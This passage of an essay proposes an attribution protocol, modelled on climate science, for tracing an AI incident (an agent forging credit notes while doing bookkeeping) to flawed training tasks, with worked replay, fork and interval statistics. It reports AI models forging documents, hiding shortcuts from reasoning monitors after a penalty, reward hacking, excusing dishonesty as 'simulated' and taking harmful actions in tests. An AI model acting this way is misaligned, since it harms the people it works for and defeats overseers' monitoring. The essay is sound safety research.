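Google had an easier task in October 2026 because it started from a known cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the error, so the error is the likely cause.

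This result is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's search, which relied on what models wrote. A classifier for bad arguments will miss a model that breaks a rule without arguing about it, so the rate of flagged episodes could fall partly because models disclose less.

The goblin behaviour was marked by a distinctive word, which a program can count in millions of answers, find in old training data and use to pair outputs that contain it with outputs that don't. To recognise biased reasoning, a grader instead has to judge what the evidence warranted, which is difficult even for people. When only one episode in 4,000 is a real case, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as they can in replays.

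Frequency also helped because OpenAI could see how goblin mentions varied between personalities and over the course of training, whereas Anthropic had four incidents in four models trained months apart. The suspected cause of the goblins was also concentrated in one reward for one personality, so there were few things to inspect. GPT-4o's flattery was common enough for users to notice within days, but it had no simple marker, and several changes may have been needed to produce it.

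OpenAI's account of the goblins is the most persuasive of the three because it shows a plausible mechanism at each step, from the reward to the outputs to the next model's data. However, it includes no comparison of training runs, so it isn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic did compare training runs but still couldn't identify the origin of the behaviour it studied.

An invented credit note falls between these cases. It is rare and can't be found by searching for a particular word, but an accountant can check it against the company's real transactions. Investigators could therefore count invented notes almost as reliably as mentions of goblins, even if they couldn't reliably recognise the reasoning that leads a model to invent them.

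## What would an attribution study of one AI incident look like?

A developer could study an invented credit note much as climate scientists study a heatwave, because an accountant can check the note against real transactions. No one seems to have published a proposal for doing this. Work that connects AI and climate science uses AI to study the weather. For example, *AI for Extreme Event Modeling and Understanding* (2024) suggests that AI imitations of climate models will soon allow attribution in near real time, and Chou and colleagues tested machine learning on wildfires.

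We therefore assembled the protocol below from existing methods: the climate scientists' sequence of steps, replays, training-data attribution and retraining experiments. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 comes closest to it, but the company scored its two forks on test scenarios and did not estimate how much any part of training changed the probability of the incident.

| Step | Heatwave | AI incident |
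|---|---|---|
| Define the event | A temperature threshold for an area and a number of days | A class of behaviour in a particular task |
| Estimate how often it happens | Weather records and climate models | Replays of the released model |
| List suspected causes | Usually greenhouse gases, known in advance | Training records and attribution methods |
| Build the counterfactual | Simulations without the extra greenhouse gases | Forks trained without the suspected data |
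| Compare the probabilities | PR and FAR from several climate models | PR and FAR from several forks |

### Deciding what to measure

The developer defines the event in writing before running any replays. For the credit note, the event could be that the agent issues any financial document that matches no real transaction while it is reconciling that month's accounts. This definition includes forged receipts but not drafts that the agent deletes. Repeating the analysis with deleted drafts included would show how much the result depends on excluding them.

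Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show why such decisions have to come first. They define a training example's influence by which behaviour is measured, how the example is changed, and how the counterfactual model is trained. They tested these choices on a simple classifier of clothing pictures. Its loss has a single lowest point, so they could calculate effects accurately rather than roughly estimate them.

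Changing any one of the choices could reorder the examples. Removing examples gave a different ranking from giving them extra weight, as did measuring the loss rather than the classifier's raw score for a label. The effect of one extra training step was almost unrelated to the influence-function estimate, which assumes that training continues until the loss reaches a new minimum. Two teams could therefore disagree about which documents mattered most without either making a mistake, as happened with the causes of the Russian heatwave.

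Climate scientists have an advantage at this step because temperature has a natural scale, which lets them report a change in intensity as well as in probability. A developer could report the amount of money in the forged documents, but a larger sum might only mean that the accounts had a larger gap.

### Replaying the month

Suppose, with new figures, that the developer replays the month 500 times with the released model, starting from the first instruction, and the model forges a document in 150 replays. That is a rate of 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.34.

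A rate this high makes the later steps practical. If it were 1 in 10,000, every fork would need tens of thousands of replays. The developer might then study a milder and more common behaviour instead, such as leaving a discrepancy unexplained. But the milder behaviour could have different causes from the severe one, as may have been the case with mild and severe biased reasoning in Anthropic's models.

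The developer can rerun the same weights that produced the note, whereas nobody can rerun the real atmosphere. Only the model's surroundings need to be simulated. For bookkeeping, the developer could restore a copy of the accounting software and that month's records, but the open internet is harder to restore. Anthropic had an AI model make up the responses of outside systems, and acknowledges that this may have made the replayed model behave unrepresentatively.

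### Finding suspected causes

The developer can narrow the search without any new training by replaying the month with saved checkpoints. Suppose the rate of the behaviour is 0.04 at the start of reinforcement learning, 0.05 halfway through and 0.30 at the end. The developer would then focus on the second half, although earlier training might have prepared the model to learn the behaviour.

Next, the developer searches the logs from that period for attempts in which the model forged a document and still earned a high score. It also uses at least two different kinds of attribution method to rank the training data by estimated influence on forgery in general, rather than on the exact words of the note. Suppose both searches lead to 400 bookkeeping tasks whose verifier checked only that the totals matched. Other suspected causes might be a reward for finishing quickly and a penalty for asking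 questions.

Flawed training tasks are a plausible cause of the behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways.

But a suspicious pattern in the logs may have little to do with the incident. Anthropic's models sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts by calling their surroundings simulated. Late in training, this happened in about 0.14% of Mythos 5's episodes in certain computer-use tasks and 0.21% of Opus 5's, yet Opus 5 behaved much better in later tests.

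Climate scientists can usually skip this search, because they aim to separate human influence from a few natural drivers. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* gives El Niño, the sun and volcanoes as examples. For an AI model, any dataset, reward or setting could be responsible, and the real cause may not be on the developer's list. Testing more candidates also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests five harmless datasets independently at the usual 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will seem to have an effect.

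On the other hand, a developer can have much more complete records than any weather service, including each training example and the score for each attempt, if it keeps them. Anthropic has fixed or removed many of the tasks in which it saw bad conduct. That is good for later models, but anyone repeating the original training would need the old versions.

### Training the forks

The developer starts twelve forks from a checkpoint saved just before the 400 flawed tasks entered training. Six forks train on the original tasks, and the other six train on the same tasks with a sound verifier that also inspects the paperwork. Each fork has its own seed and completes all the remaining stages of training. The developer then replays the month 500 times with each fork, and the graders don't know which group a replay comes from.

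| Tasks | Rate of forged documents in each fork | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 0.08, 0.31, 0.15, 0.22, 0.12, 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Sound | 0.02, 0.09, 0.03, 0.06, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.05 |

So PR is 0.20/0.05, or 4, and FAR is 0.75. The released model had the same training as the first group, but the developer leaves it out of the average. The developer investigated that model because it forged a note, so including it would tend to make p1 too high.

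Repairing the tasks is not the same as removing them, because the repaired tasks may teach honesty. A third group of forks, with unrelated tasks in place of the bookkeeping ones, would show how much of the difference comes from the flawed tasks and how much from the repaired ones.

König and colleagues treat continuing from a checkpoint as a substitute for full retraining, though the two may measure different effects. In this case the substitute works well if all the flawed tasks came after the checkpoint. If the model had trained on similar tasks before it, both groups would retain what the model learned from them, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

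A developer can build the counterfactual it wants to study, whereas climate scientists can only simulate a present-day world without the extra greenhouse gases or look back at decades when concentrations were lower.

### Two intervals from the same replays

The uncertainty in the FAR depends on what counts as one independent observation. If every replay counts, each group has n = 3,000 observations, with 600 forgeries in the first group and 150 in the second. Statisticians usually calculate the interval for a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is approximately:

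SE(log PR) = √[(1 − p1)/(n × p1) + (1 − p0)/(n × p0)] = √(0.8/600 + 0.95/150) = 0.088

The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a PR between 3.4 and 4.7, and so a FAR between 0.70 and 0.79.

But replays of the same fork share the same weights. If all six forks with the flawed tasks had a true rate of 0.20, nearly all their measured rates would be between 0.16 and 0.24. Only one of the six is in that range, so the forks' true rates must differ.

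The alternative is to treat each fork as one observation. The rates in the flawed group have a standard deviation of 0.100, so the standard error of their average is 0.100/√6 = 0.041, which is 20.5% of the average. In the sound group, the standard deviation is 0.035 and the standard error is 0.014, or 28.8% of the average. On the logarithmic scale, these relative errors combine as follows:

SE(log PR) = √(0.205² + 0.288²) = 0.353

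Twelve forks give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the developer uses a multiplier of 2.23 instead of 1.96. The 2.23 comes from the t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which is the number of forks minus one for each of the two averages.

| Independent unit | SE of log PR | 95% interval for PR | 95% interval for FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.088 | 3.4 to 4.7 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Fork | 0.353 | 1.8 to 8.8 | 0.45 to 0.89 |

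The narrow interval covers only the chance variation from replaying the same twelve models. The wide interval also covers the variation from training new forks, so it is the right one for a claim about the effect of the tasks. If a court required a doubling of risk, the narrow interval would comfortably meet that threshold, but the wide interval includes values below it.

More replays would barely help, because they reduce only the sampling part of the variance. Even with unlimited replays of these twelve forks, the interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.88. With twice as many forks and the same spread, it would narrow to between 0.58 and 0.85. Climate scientists similarly use several models because repeated runs of one model can't reveal its errors.

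The evidence that the tasks had some effect is stronger than the evidence about the size of that effect. The twelve rates can be divided into two groups of six in 924 ways, and only 8 of those separate high rates from low ones at least as cleanly as the actual grouping does.

### Reporting the result

The developer could report that, in replays of this month, repairing the tasks reduced the probability of a forged document from 0.20 to 0.05, which gives a FAR of 0.75 (interval 0.45 to 0.89). It should also publish the event definition, the starting point of the replays, the choice of checkpoint, the replacement tasks and the grader's error rate. It should state that the figures apply to continuations of one checkpoint, and that FAR is at best a lower bound on the probability that the flawed tasks were necessary for this note.

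The developer should report every fork and every suspected cause it tested. If it discarded the two forks with the highest rates as failed runs, PR would fall from 4 to 2.85. Chou and colleagues warn that averaging over several models is a safeguard only when researchers choose the models in good faith, because a party to a lawsuit could include only those that help its case. A developer could limit suspicion of such selection by telling an outside body in advance how many forks it will train and under what conditions it will discard one.

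### Where climate scientists have it easier

Climate scientists can check their results against physics. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so they would suspect an error if a study found that one degree had tripled a storm's rainfall. No comparable theory predicts how much 400 flawed tasks should increase forgery, so a developer has to rely on further experiments, such as training forks with half of the flawed tasks and checking whether their forgery rates fall between those of the two original groups.

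Training also involves many causes whose effects may depend on one another. The flawed tasks might lead to forgery only in a model that has also learned not to ask questions. If both groups of forks received the penalty for asking questions, the FAR of 0.75 would apply only to training that includes that penalty. Natural influences such as La Niña can also alter the effect of warming on a particular event, but climate scientists have far fewer causes to consider.

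The computation needed rises quickly with the number of suspected causes. Testing five causes separately, with six forks for each and six forks with the original training shared across all five tests, would take 36 forks. If each fork needed a tenth of the computation of a full training run, the study would need as much as 3.6 full runs. Climate simulations also take a lot of computation, but researchers share them and use them to study many events. A developer could likewise keep its forks and replay later incidents on them if it suspected the same tasks of causing those incidents.

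Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage. Independent groups can check a heatwave study against public temperature records and climate simulations, but König and colleagues note that companies routinely keep even the number of parameters in their proprietary models secret, and that developers of open models often leave out details of the pretraining data. Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that Mythos 5's alignment training might have carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks, but said that assessing this would require detailed information about the training process. Without that information, they could run hundreds of replays but couldn't have trained a suitable fork.

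Outsiders can still test whether a type of cause can produce a type of behaviour. Golechha and colleagues at AISI studied the effects of exploiting flawed tasks outside Anthropic's training system, and released their code and some checkpoints. This kind of work helps test the general claim that flawed tasks can cause wider misbehaviour, but showing that they did so in one company's model requires that company's data.

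Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide-ranging access to its transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. An evaluator with similar access to training could define the event and grade the replays while the developer trained the forks.

### Probabilities and mechanisms

Critics could object that a probability ratio explains nothing, because it shows only that forged documents became more common and doesn't identify the process inside the model that led to the note. Pielke's *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?* compares climate change to a change in a baseball player's batting average, which doesn't cause home runs.

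The flawed tasks can affect how often the behaviour occurs, much as a change in coaching can affect how often a player hits home runs. The developer deliberately changed the tasks and otherwise trained both groups the same way, so the difference between the groups is evidence of a causal effect. The comparison doesn't show how the tasks would cause it.

The critics have a stronger case about this particular note. As in Pearl's example of a bet on a coin, two probabilities can leave open whether a cause was necessary on one occasion, and knowledge of the mechanism may settle it. Investigators might find a direction in the model's activations that is strong in the forks with high forgery rates and weak in the others, and find that suppressing it in replays stops the forgeries. If that direction was also strong just before the released model wrote the note, there would be much stronger evidence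 that the flawed tasks caused it to write the note.

Current tools are not reliable enough to make this a routine requirement. Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal state in ordinary language, but the descriptions can be false. Another tool measures how closely the state resembles those that usually come before a given word. Anthropic treats agreement between the two as meaningful evidence, but trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more.

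Finding the mechanism wouldn't replace the forks either, because it wouldn't show which data had produced the mechanism. Vetter and colleagues had to leave that question open for the features they found.

### The situation or the training

A developer might blame the situation instead, since the forgery also depended on the manager's instruction and the permission to issue credit notes. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

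This can be true even if the training was also a cause. Suppose no fork ever forges a document when the totals match. Then the gap in the accounts has a FAR of 1, while the flawed tasks still have a FAR of 0.75 in a month with a gap.

Models also behave differently in similar situations, so the situation is not the whole explanation. Anthropic gave eight models simulated hacking exercises that had no permitted solution. Sonnet 5 took a severely harmful action in 12% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%. The conditions were not identical, because an automated auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, but the differences were probably too small to explain the gap.

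The developer would have a better argument if nearly every fork in both groups forged a document. Then p1 and p0 would both be close to 1, so the flawed tasks would have a FAR near zero. The cause might then be the manager's instruction or earlier training that all the forks shared. The effect of the tasks may also vary between situations, so the developer should replay other months and other companies' accounts before blaming the tasks for forgery in general.

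### The released model and its alternatives

The released model forged documents in 30% of replays, compared with an average of 20% for the six forks with the same tasks. The customer might reply that the forks' average is irrelevant because only the released model did its bookkeeping.

The developer can't retrain the released model on sound tasks while keeping every chance event in training the same, but the six forks trained on sound tasks suggest how it might have behaved. Their rates range from 0.01 to 0.09. If the released model's rate with sound tasks would also have been in that range, its FAR is between 0.70 and 0.97. A seventh fork might fall outside the range, but on this evidence the flawed tasks probably account for most of the released model's tendency.

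The customer's objection would matter more if the released model had a rate of 0.08, like the best of the forks with flawed tasks. The same calculation would then give a range from −0.13 to 0.88. A negative value would mean that this model would have forged documents more often with sound tasks. Because the range includes negative values, the study could not show that the flawed tasks had made this particular model worse, even though they make models worse on average.

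Forking from a later checkpoint would bring the comparison closer to the released model, much as a storyline study stays closer to the actual weather. But if the model had already trained on half of the flawed tasks at that checkpoint, the comparison would measure only the effect of the other half. The earlier checkpoint would be more useful to a developer deciding whether to use the tasks again, because the next model will have a different random seed, and chance will affect its training differently.
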